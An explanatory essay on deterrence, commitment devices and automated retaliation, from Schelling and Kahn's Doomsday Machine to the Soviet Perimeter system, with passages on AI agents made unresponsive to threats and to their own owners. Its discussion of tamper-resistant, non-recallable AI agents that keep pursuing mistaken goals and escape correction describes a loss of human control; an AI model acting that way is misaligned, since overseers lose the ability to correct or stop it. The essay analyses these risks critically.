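# Making military AI unresponsive in order to deter, and the loss of control that follows

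## Deterrence, credibility and what it means for a system to be unresponsive

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something by threatening consequences if they do it. A threat works only if its target believes it, and states have long looked for ways to make theirs more believable. One way is to have the threat carried out by a system that an enemy cannot bargain with, frighten or call off. The best-known attempt is Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to let nuclear retaliation go ahead even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Artificial intelligence widens the range of systems that could carry out such threats, but it also makes an old problem worse. If no adversary can stop the system, its owner may be unable to stop it either, which is dangerous if the system malfunctions or pursues a goal its owner never intended.

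### Threats and the trouble with carrying them out

Most of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which Biddle (2020) explains for military readers in *Coercion Theory*. Coercion means using threats to change what another party does. It includes deterrence and compellence, Schelling's word for a threat that aims to make someone act, or stop what they have already begun. Deterrent punishment begins if the target takes the forbidden action, while compellent punishment usually continues until the target complies. Coercion differs from brute force, such as an army seizing a town, because it depends on the target's decision. This makes it unreliable even for strong states. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

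A state can deter by denial, convincing the attacker that the attack would fail, or by punishment, threatening to hurt the attacker whether or not the attack succeeds. During the Cold War, NATO had fewer ground troops than the Warsaw Pact, so according to Biddle both kinds of threat relied heavily on American nuclear weapons. Punishment requires weapons that can survive the initial attack, which strategists call second-strike forces. The standard example is missile submarines, because they are hard to find.

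A second-strike force gives a state the ability to retaliate but doesn't guarantee that it would. Suppose state B is considering a nuclear attack on state A, with invented numbers for the outcomes. A loses 100 in the attack and a further 50 if it retaliates, because B then fires its remaining missiles. B gains 10 if A does not retaliate and loses 200 if it does. If B puts the probability of retaliation at *p*, its expected gain from attacking is 10(1 − *p*) − 200*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 10/210, or about 5 percent. Because the punishment is so large, a chance of retaliation slightly above one in twenty is enough to deter B.

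But B can also work out the choice A will face after an attack. A will already have lost 100, and retaliating would raise the loss to 150. If A cares only about limiting its losses, it will hold back. B can foresee this, so *p* falls to zero and B attacks. Announcing the threat more loudly does not help much, because a bluffing state would gain from making the same announcement. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager describe this as the reason credible signals sometimes have to be costly, since a bluffer will not send a costly signal.

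The same thought has a moral version. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, recounts the objection that no truly moral agent could be willing to retaliate, because by then deterrence has failed and the killing serves no useful purpose. An attacker who thinks the other side's leaders share that scruple has one more reason to doubt their threat to retaliate.

How serious the problem is in practice depends on what is at stake. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his book, observes that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, while he had heard Frenchmen doubt that America would launch missiles to defend France. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, argue that humans evolved a taste for revenge which overrides cost-benefit thinking, and that a second strike is credible because everyone recognises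 this taste in everyone else. That seems plausible for a living leader whose own cities have been attacked. It is weaker where the victim is an ally, as they concede, and it does not help if the attack has killed the people who would have wanted revenge. Their conclusion leaves room for machines, since it holds that deterrence needs either a truly vengeful policymaker or one who can tie their own hands, so that policy becomes as automatic and irreversible as vengeance. An arrangement that ties a policymaker's hands is a commitment device. It removes or penalises a later choice in advance, so that others believe the state will not make it.

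### Three kinds of automation

The word "automatic" can describe several quite different kinds of machine. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade of unmanned weapons programmed to engage any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. These weapons follow a fixed rule that a person wrote beforehand, so anyone who knows the rule and the sensor reading can predict what they will do.

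Nobody writes down the condition that a machine-learning classifier applies. Engineers show a program many labelled examples (this one is a tank, that one is a minivan), and the program adjusts its parameters until its labels mostly agree with theirs. It then scores each new reading, and the weapon fires if the score passes a threshold. Sacks notes that the neural networks inside such systems are black boxes, so engineers struggle to say how a system will act in a given situation. Sacks also notes that real combat often lies outside what the training covered.

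A fixed rule can still depend on a classifier. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, considers weapons stationed in South Korea and programmed to strike North Korean targets if a critical mass of troops crosses the demilitarised zone. To apply this rule, the system has to identify North Korean troops in sensor data and count them. Leys worries that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could trigger the strike.

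An AI agent takes in reports, orders and messages, draws inferences from them, chooses among courses of action and revises its plan as events unfold. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, counts delegating decisions to AI agents among the current or near-term military uses of AI, and sees it as especially relevant to nuclear command and control. Unlike a mine, an agent built on a language model can parse an ultimatum, weigh it and reply. This ability is a drawback for anyone who wants a machine to carry out a commitment that nobody can talk it out of.

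How a machine decides is a separate question from how much control people keep over it. Leys describes the common scheme, set out by Human Rights Watch, in which people are "in the loop" if they pick the targets, "on the loop" if the machine picks them and a supervisor can override it, and "out of the loop" if no one can. A weapon may also move between these settings. Sacks suggests that a state could openly switch its weapons to autonomous operation during a crisis to show its determination. The scheme can overstate a supervisor's control when a weapon acts quickly. Crews can set the Phalanx gun on American warships to fire at incoming missiles without approval, because waiting for approval could lose the ship. A supervisor who is formally on that loop may have no time to intervene. Leys also reports an objection from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, that control is rarely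 all or nothing, and that a machine may have more of it over one part of a mission than over another. Both objections are fair, and they are a reason to examine each means of control separately.

### Levers, and five ways to take them away

Call any means of changing or stopping what a system does a lever. The main ones are:

- an order
- shutdown
- reprogramming
- a threat
- an offer
- physical force

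An owner normally controls a military AI system through orders, shutdown and reprogramming, and can use an override to cancel an automatic action. An enemy can try to influence the system with threats, offers and force, or to take control of it by hacking it or forging the owner's orders. The enemy can also attack the owner with a decapitation strike, which kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces.

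An unresponsive system is one whose designers have taken some of these levers away. People use the word for at least five different properties:

1. *Isolation*: the system cannot receive threats or offers.
2. *Indifference*: it receives them but gives them no weight.
3. *Irrevocability*: nobody can recall its action after something has triggered it.
4. *Continuity*: it keeps working when its commanders are dead or cut off.
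5. *Tamper resistance*: it withstands attempts to alter, disable or hijack it.

None of the five can extend to everything the enemy does. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book, Schelling insists that the pain must appear to depend on the victim's behaviour. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the victim is also assured that stopping will prevent the shot. A deterrent machine can therefore ignore everything the enemy says, but it has to respond correctly to whether the enemy has crossed the line. For compellence, Schelling points out, the coercer must also be able to stop or reverse the action when the enemy complies, since otherwise the enemy has no reason to comply. This makes an irrevocable device close to useless for forcing an enemy to withdraw, though it can still guard a border.

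A minefield, for example, is isolated because its mines cannot receive messages, so the question of whether it is indifferent to them does not arise. Each explosion is irrevocable, and the field keeps working even if every general is dead. But an ordinary minefield has little tamper resistance. Engineers from either army can clear it, given time and protection, so its owner can still remove it by force despite being unable to give it orders.

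An officer with sealed orders is nearly the opposite. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, for use if a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain and killed those in authority. Forces News lists four instructions that a letter could contain: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command. People believe these are the options, but nobody has documented them; Pashby, in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*, reports that the Ministry of Defence holds no record of them. The arrangement provides continuity, but almost nothing else on the list. The crew still pays attention to the outside world. According to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*, it makes a series of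 checks before the captain opens the letter, including listening for radio transmissions. A prime minister can also change the orders at any time while in office. Since one possible order is to hold fire, the letters preserve the chain of command without promising retaliation.

A ballistic missile is irrevocable once launched because its owner chose tamper resistance over the ability to destroy it in flight. The Federation of American Scientists explains that nobody can alter the missile's course after its fuel has burned, unless the warhead can manoeuvre or has guidance for the final stretch. But it can still be destroyed if it carries explosives that a safety officer can set off by remote control, as missiles on test flights usually have. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser as saying that the US Strategic Air Command refused to fit the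 same device to operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in midflight.

A leader who feigns madness has none of the five properties. Richard Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war, an idea he called the "Madman theory". He was only pretending to be indifferent, since he heard every message and could change his mind at any moment. McDermott and colleagues judge that the pretence did not seem to work. Schelling gives a stranger example, Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian leader of the early 1950s. Western diplomats could not tell whether he understood their warnings, which from the outside looks like isolation. Schelling writes that a threat cannot work on a man who cannot hear you, cannot understand you or cannot control himself.

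For an AI agent commanding drones, most of these properties depend on how it is built and deployed. By default it can receive messages, so isolating it means cutting its links. Indifference has to come from its training or instructions, as it would have to come from an officer's character. Continuity is fairly easy if the agent runs on hardware in the field. Tamper resistance is doubtful. Leys cites the argument that any weapon able to pick out proper targets in a chaotic battle must run software so complex that it will contain flaws hackers can exploit.

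| Case | Isolation | Indifference | Irrevocability | Continuity | Tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minefield | Yes | Does not arise | Yes, once a mine explodes | Yes | Weak |
| Officer with sealed orders | Only when out of contact | Depends on the officer | Not before launch | Yes | Some |
| Nuclear missile in flight | Yes | Does not arise | Yes | Yes | Yes against signals, no against interceptors |
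| Leader feigning madness | No | Pretended | No | No | Does not arise |
| AI agent commanding drones | If its links are cut | If training instils it | If it has no recall | If it runs in the field | Doubtful |

### Which properties block the owner too

Indifference to an enemy's threats need not reduce the owner's control. A disciplined officer ignores them and still obeys a superior, and a machine could in principle do the same, provided it can tell a real order from a forged one. Continuity is also harmless in itself. Under the British system of letters of last resort, the prime minister keeps full control while alive and in contact.

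Irrevocability by definition prevents everyone, including the owner, from stopping the system once it has been triggered, though the owner may still be able to switch it off before then. Isolation and tamper resistance can also shut out the owner, depending on how the engineers achieve them. A lock keeps out only intruders if the owner has the key, but a weapon with no receiver shuts out the owner as well. Leys notes that commanders who protect autonomous weapons from hacking by cutting their wireless links create new command problems for themselves.

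Some would make a system unresponsive on purpose. In *Consideration of the use of autonomous, non-recallable unmanned vehicles and programs*, Straub (2016) examines vehicles and software that nobody can call back as a deterrent, and compares them both to mutual assured destruction and to the Japanese soldiers who went on fighting for years after 1945. Others could lose the ability to recall a system by accident. In one of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships, and the two sides then destroy much of each other's satellite communications. A ceasefire follows two weeks later, but a submersible that has not received word of it sinks a cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot call off the others, and China walks out of the talks. The submersibles have no defect. Their continuity, combined with their isolation once the satellites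 are gone, is enough to prevent their owner from stopping them. Lonergan argues more generally that autonomy may make a threat more credible, but can ruin the reassurance that has to accompany it if nobody can reverse the decision, or even if the adversary is unsure whether anyone can.

An owner who makes an AI agent unresponsive gives up more than the ability to recall it. Unlike a mine, an agent that nobody can reprogram keeps whatever goals it has, including mistaken ones, and goes on making new plans to pursue them. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its legitimate operators. The corrigibility of a tamper-resistant agent depends on whether its builders left those operators a key.

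## Why giving up a choice can make a threat believable

An extra option can hurt a state that never has to use it, because an opponent who is watching will plan around the option he expects the state to prefer. A state may therefore gain by destroying its own option to back down. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, traces this idea to his time as a graduate student, when he read reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* but not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he repeatedly saw the idea apply.

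### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains the idea with the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer and that the seller would sell for as little as $16,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no deal, and both know it, so neither can easily make a final offer that the other has to believe. The buyer can swear that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller knows this is false.

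The buyer can make his threat true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 for a house worth $20,000, so he really would walk away. At $16,000 he still gains $4,000, and the seller must take that price or lose the sale. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", and here the buyer benefits from making every higher price worse for himself.

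This works only if the buyer cannot get out of the bet and the seller knows it. If the seller doesn't know, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The seller must also remain free to accept. Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, says a committed party leaves the opponent the "last clear chance" to prevent the outcome both want to avoid.

Even an enforceable bet has a weakness, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The bet has then only moved the bargaining to someone who may be harder to reach. A retaliation machine would have the same weakness, because an enemy can put pressure on anyone able to rewrite its program, even though the program itself can't be bribed.

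A threat to retaliate starts out false, like the buyer's claim, and the threatener has to make it true by changing his incentives or giving up control of the decision. Schelling suggests that a man who visibly carries explosives that any assault would set off may be safer than one who keeps control over them. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes the bomb-making chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who walks past the London police with his hand on a rubber ball that would blow up everyone nearby if he squeezed it. The chemist keeps control, so his safety depends entirely on the police believing that he is the kind of man who would squeeze it. A government cannot easily acquire that sort of character, but an automatic device is one way to make its threat believable without it.

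Many everyday arrangements protect people from threats by removing a choice. Schelling gives the example of time locks on bank vaults, which leave a robber with nothing to gain by threatening a clerk who cannot open the vault. He also lists numbered traffic tickets that a policeman cannot erase, and trucks with signs announcing that the driver does not control the alarm and lock.

### Being out of reach

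Someone who cannot receive a threat has a related advantage. Schelling imagines people bargaining by letter in a culture where the words "cross my heart" make an offer binding. If one of them is known to be unreachable, the other's letter cannot stop him from making his own binding offer, so the other has to hold back or risk both being bound to incompatible offers. But being unreachable helps only before the opponent commits. If a messenger brings an already binding threat while a man is out of town, he will suffer the consequences anyway.

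Some governments have told their soldiers in advance to ignore any later order to stop or give up. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, to treat any order to stop as false, and to go on resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb in retaliation. A Swiss order of April 1940 likewise told every soldier to regard any instruction to give up as enemy propaganda. Schelling thinks the main purpose was discipline and morale, but that such rules could also help to deter an invader, and he warns that they can be quite dangerous. Norway's rule would have kept officers from obeying a forged surrender order, but it would also have made it harder for the real government to arrange a ceasefire.

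According to the American diplomat Averell Harriman, Nikita Khrushchev told him in 1959 that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically", and Khrushchev's colleagues around the table repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling doubts that the United States should rely on a similar ritual to make its threats credible, but he accepts the logic behind it. He writes that if America could credibly arrange matters so that it had to carry out a threat, doing so would not be crazy, provided the Soviet leaders understood the consequences and could control themselves. That proviso matters because an automatic threat cannot deter an act that the other side's leaders did not choose.

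### The steering wheel

The best-known example of such a commitment is from *On Escalation*, a 1965 book by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. Kahn's driver gets into the car drunk, wears dark glasses and, once he is going fast, throws the steering wheel out of the window, which wins him the game if his opponent is watching. In a simpler version in Schelling's 1956 essay, a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver sees this and has to yield.

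Invented payoffs show what the driver gains. In each cell, A's result comes first.

| | B yields | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| A commits | +10, −10 | −1000, −1000 |

Suppose first that the drivers choose at the same moment, and that A thinks B will commit with probability *q*. If A yields, A's expected result is −10*q*. If A commits, it is 10(1 − *q*) − 1000*q*, or 10 − 1010*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 1 percent, so A should commit only if A is more than 99 percent sure that B will yield. B faces the same calculation about A, so neither driver has an obvious right move.

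Now suppose A throws out the steering wheel while B watches. B no longer has to guess whether A will swerve. B would lose 10 by yielding and 1000 by going straight, so B yields and A gets +10. A's gain comes entirely from B knowing that A can no longer swerve. If B isn't looking, or has just thrown out a steering wheel too, both lose 1000.

### How certain does punishment have to be?

Deterrence has a similar threshold. It came to about 5 percent for state B, which stood to gain 10 from an unpunished attack and to lose 200 from a punished one. If those amounts are *g* and *L*, and *p* is the probability of retaliation, the expected gain from attacking, (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, is negative when

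*p* > *g*/(*g* + *L*).

With *g* = 10 and *L* = 990, the threshold is 10/1000, or 1 percent. The chicken game has the same threshold because a driver who commits instead of yielding gains 10 if the other yields and loses an extra 990 if the other commits. The required probability of retaliation falls as the punishment gets worse, from 10 percent when *L* is 90 to 0.1 percent when *L* is 9,990.

The rule assumes that the attacker compares expected values and takes small probabilities seriously. Someone who treats a 1 percent risk as no risk will attack anyway. The threshold also rises with what the attacker hopes to gain or to avoid losing. A government that believes it will fall unless it attacks might put *g* at 500. With *L* still at 990, retaliation would have to be about 34 percent likely to deter it.

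If a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter, a state may have no reason to make retaliation certain, and Schelling (1960) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that often it should not. He sets the opponent's unpunished gain at 1 and the loss from punishment at *X*, which gives a threshold probability of 1/(1 + *X*), the same formula in different units. The threatener gets 1 if the opponent complies, 0 if the opponent misbehaves and goes unpunished, and −*Y* if the punishment is carried out, since it hurts both sides. There is some chance *P* that the threat will fail however severe it is, because the opponent did not understand it, had already committed himself, or wants something different from what the threatener supposed.

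If *X* and *Y* are both 99 and *P* is 5 percent, a threat that is certain to be carried out is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4 to the threatener, which is worse than making no threat. If the chance of carrying it out is only just above 1 percent, the threat deters the same opponents and is worth about 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.01 × 99 = 0.90.

Schelling reaches a similar conclusion about threats that may go off by accident. He assumes that this risk grows with the probability of punishment, as a dog that is more likely to bite trespassers is also more likely to bite innocent passers-by. Suppose that a threat certain to be carried out if the opponent defies it also has a 2 percent chance of going off if the opponent complies. With the same *Y*, and leaving out the other kind of failure, this threat is worth −1 to the threatener. A threat with a 1 percent chance of being carried out has only a 0.02 percent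 chance of accident, and is worth +0.98.

These results depend on the chance of failure staying the same whatever the size of the threat, an assumption Schelling admits is somewhat special. If opponents differ in how much they fear punishment, a more certain threat will deter more of them, and the best probability may be well above the minimum.

### Leaving something to chance

A state cannot create a 1 percent chance of retaliation just by announcing one, since its leaders would still have to choose after an attack. Schelling points out that a state that says it *may* act is admitting it has kept the power to decide. A threat to retaliate with some probability is believable only if the chance comes from something the state does not control.

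Schelling's ideal device is a "little black box" containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and each spin has a known probability of setting off total war. The box's owner tells the Soviets the odds and shows them that the box will keep running until they meet his demands and that he cannot stop it. The owner never has to decide on war, so the Soviets gain nothing by doubting his nerve. Schelling adds that the box may be less risky the more automatic it is, because an enemy who expects the owner to lose his nerve will hold out longer, so the wheel will spin more times.

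Unlike a fully automatic commitment, the black box imposes risk as soon as its owner switches it on. A tripwire that is certain to fire does nothing while the enemy stays behind the line, so its severity does no harm if the wiring is sound and the enemy is deterred. The box's immediate risk makes it suitable for compellence, where the enemy has to act to end the danger, but the odds must be low enough for the owner to bear until the enemy complies. At 1 percent a week, the chance of disaster reaches almost 10 percent after ten weeks and about 41 percent after a year. A box with a 50 percent daily chance would probably destroy both sides before the enemy had time to withdraw.

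The principle doesn't require such a box. In Schelling's simplest example, a man in a boat tells his companion to row or he will tip them both into the water. The companion doesn't believe him, but is more impressed if the man starts rocking the boat so that it might really capsize. This is brinkmanship, which Schelling defines as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where a person may slip despite trying not to, and drag down anyone roped to him. The usual picture of a sharp cliff edge is misleading because someone standing on firm ground can still decide whether to jump.

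In a real crisis, the element of chance comes from false alarms, faulty communications, officers acting on delegated authority, and leaders who misjudge each other's commitments. Schelling thinks this risk can deter even when nobody intends it. If the Soviet government expects any crisis to put both sides' forces on alert, and expects the alert to make accidental war more likely, it has a reason to avoid the crisis whatever Washington says. Getting through one crisis safely should not reassure it much, because one safe outcome doesn't show that the risk was low.

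Defence in Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) applies this reasoning to an AI system running one side of a confrontation. A state that switches on the system with no ability to intervene afterwards has given up control, and since the system might or might not escalate, the state leaves something to chance. The article raises two difficulties. The fear this creates is useful only if the enemy has not switched on a similar system, because machines would not be intimidated as people are. The uncertainty also comes partly from the fact that people cannot inspect the workings of modern AI. The owner of Schelling's roulette wheel picks the odds and publishes them, whereas a government that hands a crisis to an opaque AI system may want a 1 percent risk of war and get 20 percent, and neither government would know.

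Brinkmanship also assumes that governments in a crisis read risks and respond to them roughly as the model requires. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) disputes this, arguing that Schelling misrepresents the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam. It attributes the fault to microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War, and links it to a wider American habit of substituting technical fixes and military force for political insight. The model's algebra still follows from its assumptions, but this criticism is a good reason not to treat the payoffs as known. The objection to technical fixes applies especially to a retaliation machine.

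### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn described an extreme case of full automation, which he called the Doomsday Machine. He asked readers to imagine that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device able to destroy all human life. It would be buried deep underground and connected to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device. Kahn used the example to test the idea that the best deterrent is simply the one that makes attack least attractive, and wasn't recommending that anyone build the machine.

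Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. The machine does very well on most of these criteria. It is as frightening as a deterrent could be, inexorable because no human has to go through with the retaliation, and persuasive because even a dull-witted enemy can understand it. Kahn thought it might well be cheap compared with a large force of bombers and missiles, and he was prepared to assume that it would make accidents and miscalculations less likely.

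Kahn rejected the Doomsday Machine because nobody could control it. Even a deterrent that almost never fails has to be judged partly by what happens when it does, and a failure of this one would automatically kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene. Kahn had once hesitated to discuss the idea because he worried that some officer would write a formal requirement for it. But nearly everyone he asked rejected it, except some scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible.

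He also considered a more ambitious version, with a computer well informed about world affairs. The United States would draw up a code of everything the Soviets must not do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The computer would have to judge whether a political or military act broke a rule, which is much harder than counting explosions. An enemy could also build a similar machine with its own code, and it might be impossible to obey both codes.

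After rejecting the Doomsday Machine, Kahn asked his readers how many people it is acceptable to risk to prevent a surprise attack, if it is wrong to risk the whole human race. The question was awkward because the nuclear forces of 1960 already threatened many millions. He objected to the Doomsday Machine both because it would kill more people than those forces and because it would act without a human decision. His objection would be weaker against an automatic system that could do only limited damage, though someone would still have to show that the damage was limited.

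In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The president then learns that the Soviets have built a doomsday device that will go off automatically if a bomb falls or if anyone tries to disarm it. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, explains that the device is terrifying, easy to understand and completely convincing because it rules out human meddling. His description is close to Kahn's list without controllability. The device has failed to deter anyone because the Soviet premier was waiting to announce it at a party congress the following Monday.

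In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets keep their doomsday machine secret, but announcing it might not have saved anyone. The general who orders the attack is deranged and might have ignored the machine even if he had known about it. Both governments try to stop the bombers, and the Americans recall most of them, but one has a damaged radio and drops its bomb. This triggers the machine, which the Soviets deliberately made impossible to stop, so the disaster goes ahead although neither government wants it.

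### Intending to do what one would have no reason to do

Philosophers have asked whether a rational person could sincerely make Schelling's kind of threat without any device. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka considers someone who can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people if it happens. Forming the intention seems right, because it will probably prevent the attack, and then nobody will have to retaliate. But if the attack did happen, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argues that a rational and morally good person who understands this cannot form the intention, because nobody can sincerely intend to do something they know they will have decisive reason not to do. Such a person might even be right to try to corrupt their own character so that they would retaliate.

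His later "toxin puzzle" leaves out the moral question. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make them ill for a day. The billionaire pays before the time for drinking, and people can keep the money without drinking. But a rational person can foresee having no reason to drink tomorrow, and so finds it hard to intend to tonight. The nuclear threat is similar because the benefit comes from intending to retaliate, and retaliating would only do harm.

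David Gauthier gave the opposite answer in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He held that if it is rational to adopt a conditional intention, it is also rational to carry it out when the condition arises. In the example of state A, the state loses 100 in an attack and a further 50 if it retaliates. Intending to retaliate lowers the chance of attack from 30 percent to 2 percent and the expected loss from 30 to 3, so the state should adopt the intention. More controversially, Gauthier held that if the attack comes anyway, the state should retaliate, because retaliating is part of a policy that was rational to adopt.

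The obvious reply is that the policy has already failed by then, and losing another 50 won't bring back its benefits. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, also from 1984, shows how one can accept the first half of Gauthier's argument without accepting the second. In an example based on Schelling, a man facing an armed robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats have no effect on him. Parfit says that taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Gauthier retreated from his position in a 1994 article, *Assure and Threaten*, which held that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. A failed nuclear threat doesn't pass this test, because the state that retaliates loses 150 and would have lost at most 100 without the threat. Gauthier's later view seems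 right for a person who can still choose, but it doesn't solve Schelling's problem.

A machine does solve part of the problem. Kavka's puzzle excludes outside arrangements, such as hiring a killer to make sure one drinks the toxin, because they would make drinking the sensible choice. A state trying to deter an attack can use such arrangements. Its leaders can build and switch on a retaliation system in advance, when doing so may prevent a war. They need not intend to make any decision after an attack, so nobody has to be irrational at the moment of retaliation.

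The difficult choice is now whether to build the machine, and the answer depends on how reliable it is and how large the loss would be if deterrence failed. With a loss of 150, a reliable machine lowers the expected loss of the state in the example by 27. An 18 percent chance of the machine starting the same war by mistake would cancel that benefit. With Kahn's machine, the loss is 10,000, so even a 2 percent chance of attack gives an expected loss of 200, compared with 30 for making no threat. The moral question also moves to this earlier choice. A leader who would refuse to order the killing of millions after an attack has to decide whether it is any better to arrange for it beforehand.

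If the state's leaders keep an off switch for the machine, the threat to retaliate is still hard to believe. Once an attack has begun, they have the same reasons to switch the machine off as they would have had to withhold an order to retaliate, and an enemy who knows about the switch can expect them to use it. Removing the switch removes that expectation, but it also leaves the leaders with no way to stop the machine when there has been no attack.

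## Perimeter and other plans for retaliation without leaders

Soviet engineers partly avoided choosing between a retaliation machine that leaders can switch off and one that nobody can. Their system, Perimeter, left leaders in control while they were alive and in touch with their forces, but allowed retaliation to go ahead if they were killed or cut off. This is called a dead-hand system. Other nuclear states have faced the same problem and have mostly relied on people to solve it.

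### What Soviet planners feared

A state can have thousands of missiles that would survive an attack and still fire none of them, if the attack kills the few people entitled to give the order. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Soviet designers devised Perimeter in the 1970s so that a sudden strike on the top nuclear commanders could not paralyse the arsenal. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who took on the troubled project and made it work, later studied the problem with computer models at a General Staff think tank. He concluded, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), that the "brains" of the nuclear forces were more vulnerable than the rockets and warheads.

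The fear grew in late 1983, when the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners thought these could hit Moscow within minutes, leaving almost no time to confirm a warning and decide what to do. The missiles made Perimeter, which was already years old as a project, look more urgent.

### From activation to launch

In peacetime Perimeter could not launch anything. The General Staff, the highest body in the Soviet military, had to activate it during a crisis by sending what Blair calls a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff otherwise kept to itself so that nobody lower down could fire missiles without permission. Once the station had the codes, it could assemble a valid launch order without further help.

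Instruments then monitored for signs of a nuclear attack. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* lists three kinds of data: ground shocks, flashes of light and jumps in air pressure. An earthquake produces a ground shock without a nuclear flash, and lightning produces a flash without much of a shock, so requiring all three signals together can rule out many natural causes.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, after a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, Perimeter checked for a working communication link to the General Staff's war room before starting any retaliation. If the link worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further signs of attack, Perimeter shut down, because someone was presumably still alive to order a counterattack. If the link was dead, authority to launch passed immediately to whoever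 was on duty in a protected bunker, who could have been a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old officer just out of the academy. Beudot says three duty officers staffed the post.

The order still had to reach the missiles, and an attack might have destroyed the cables and radio masts that normally carried it. Perimeter therefore used command rockets, which carried transmitters instead of warheads. According to Blair, the radio station would send the order through a buried low-frequency antenna to launch complexes as far as 600 miles away. The command rockets there, in silos built for SS-17 missiles or on mobile launchers, would record the order and take off automatically. They would fly for about half an hour over all the Soviet missile fields, transmitting the launch order directly to the missiles below, which would launch without any action by their crews.

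Blair's article also describes a full rehearsal on 13 November 1984. A mock war room in Leningrad sent the activation message to the station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like a routine test. The rehearsal showed that an order could travel from the war room to a missile, but not how well the sensors would recognise a real attack, because nobody set off a nuclear weapon for them to detect. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

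### Who would have decided

In every detailed account of Perimeter, the General Staff had to activate the system. Once the command rockets were in the air, the rest of the process was automatic and nobody in the missile fields could intervene. The accounts differ on the role of the crew in the bunker.

Sources disagree about how automated Perimeter was. Blair calls it a doomsday machine. He says a small team had to be present, but only "to carry out certain mechanical procedures", and that everything else was totally automated. IEEE Spectrum says the person in the bunker had a real choice about whether to press the button. Yarynich also thought that people mattered, and in 1994 he replied to Blair in the *New York Times* with "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". West Hawaii Today calls the system "partially automatic".

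David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), for which Yarynich was a main source, helps to explain the confusion. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a version in which a computer alone would order the launch, but decided against it. They built Perimeter instead, which kept duty officers in the chain. Writers have used the nickname "Dead Hand" for both, so it is easy to attribute the properties of the rejected design to Perimeter.

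Yarynich had inside knowledge of the system, so his evidence on its design probably deserves more weight than Blair's label, although Yarynich was also defending his own work. Blair got his account from Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter. The two descriptions may be closer than they sound, because an officer who has to turn a key is performing a mechanical procedure but can also refuse to do it.

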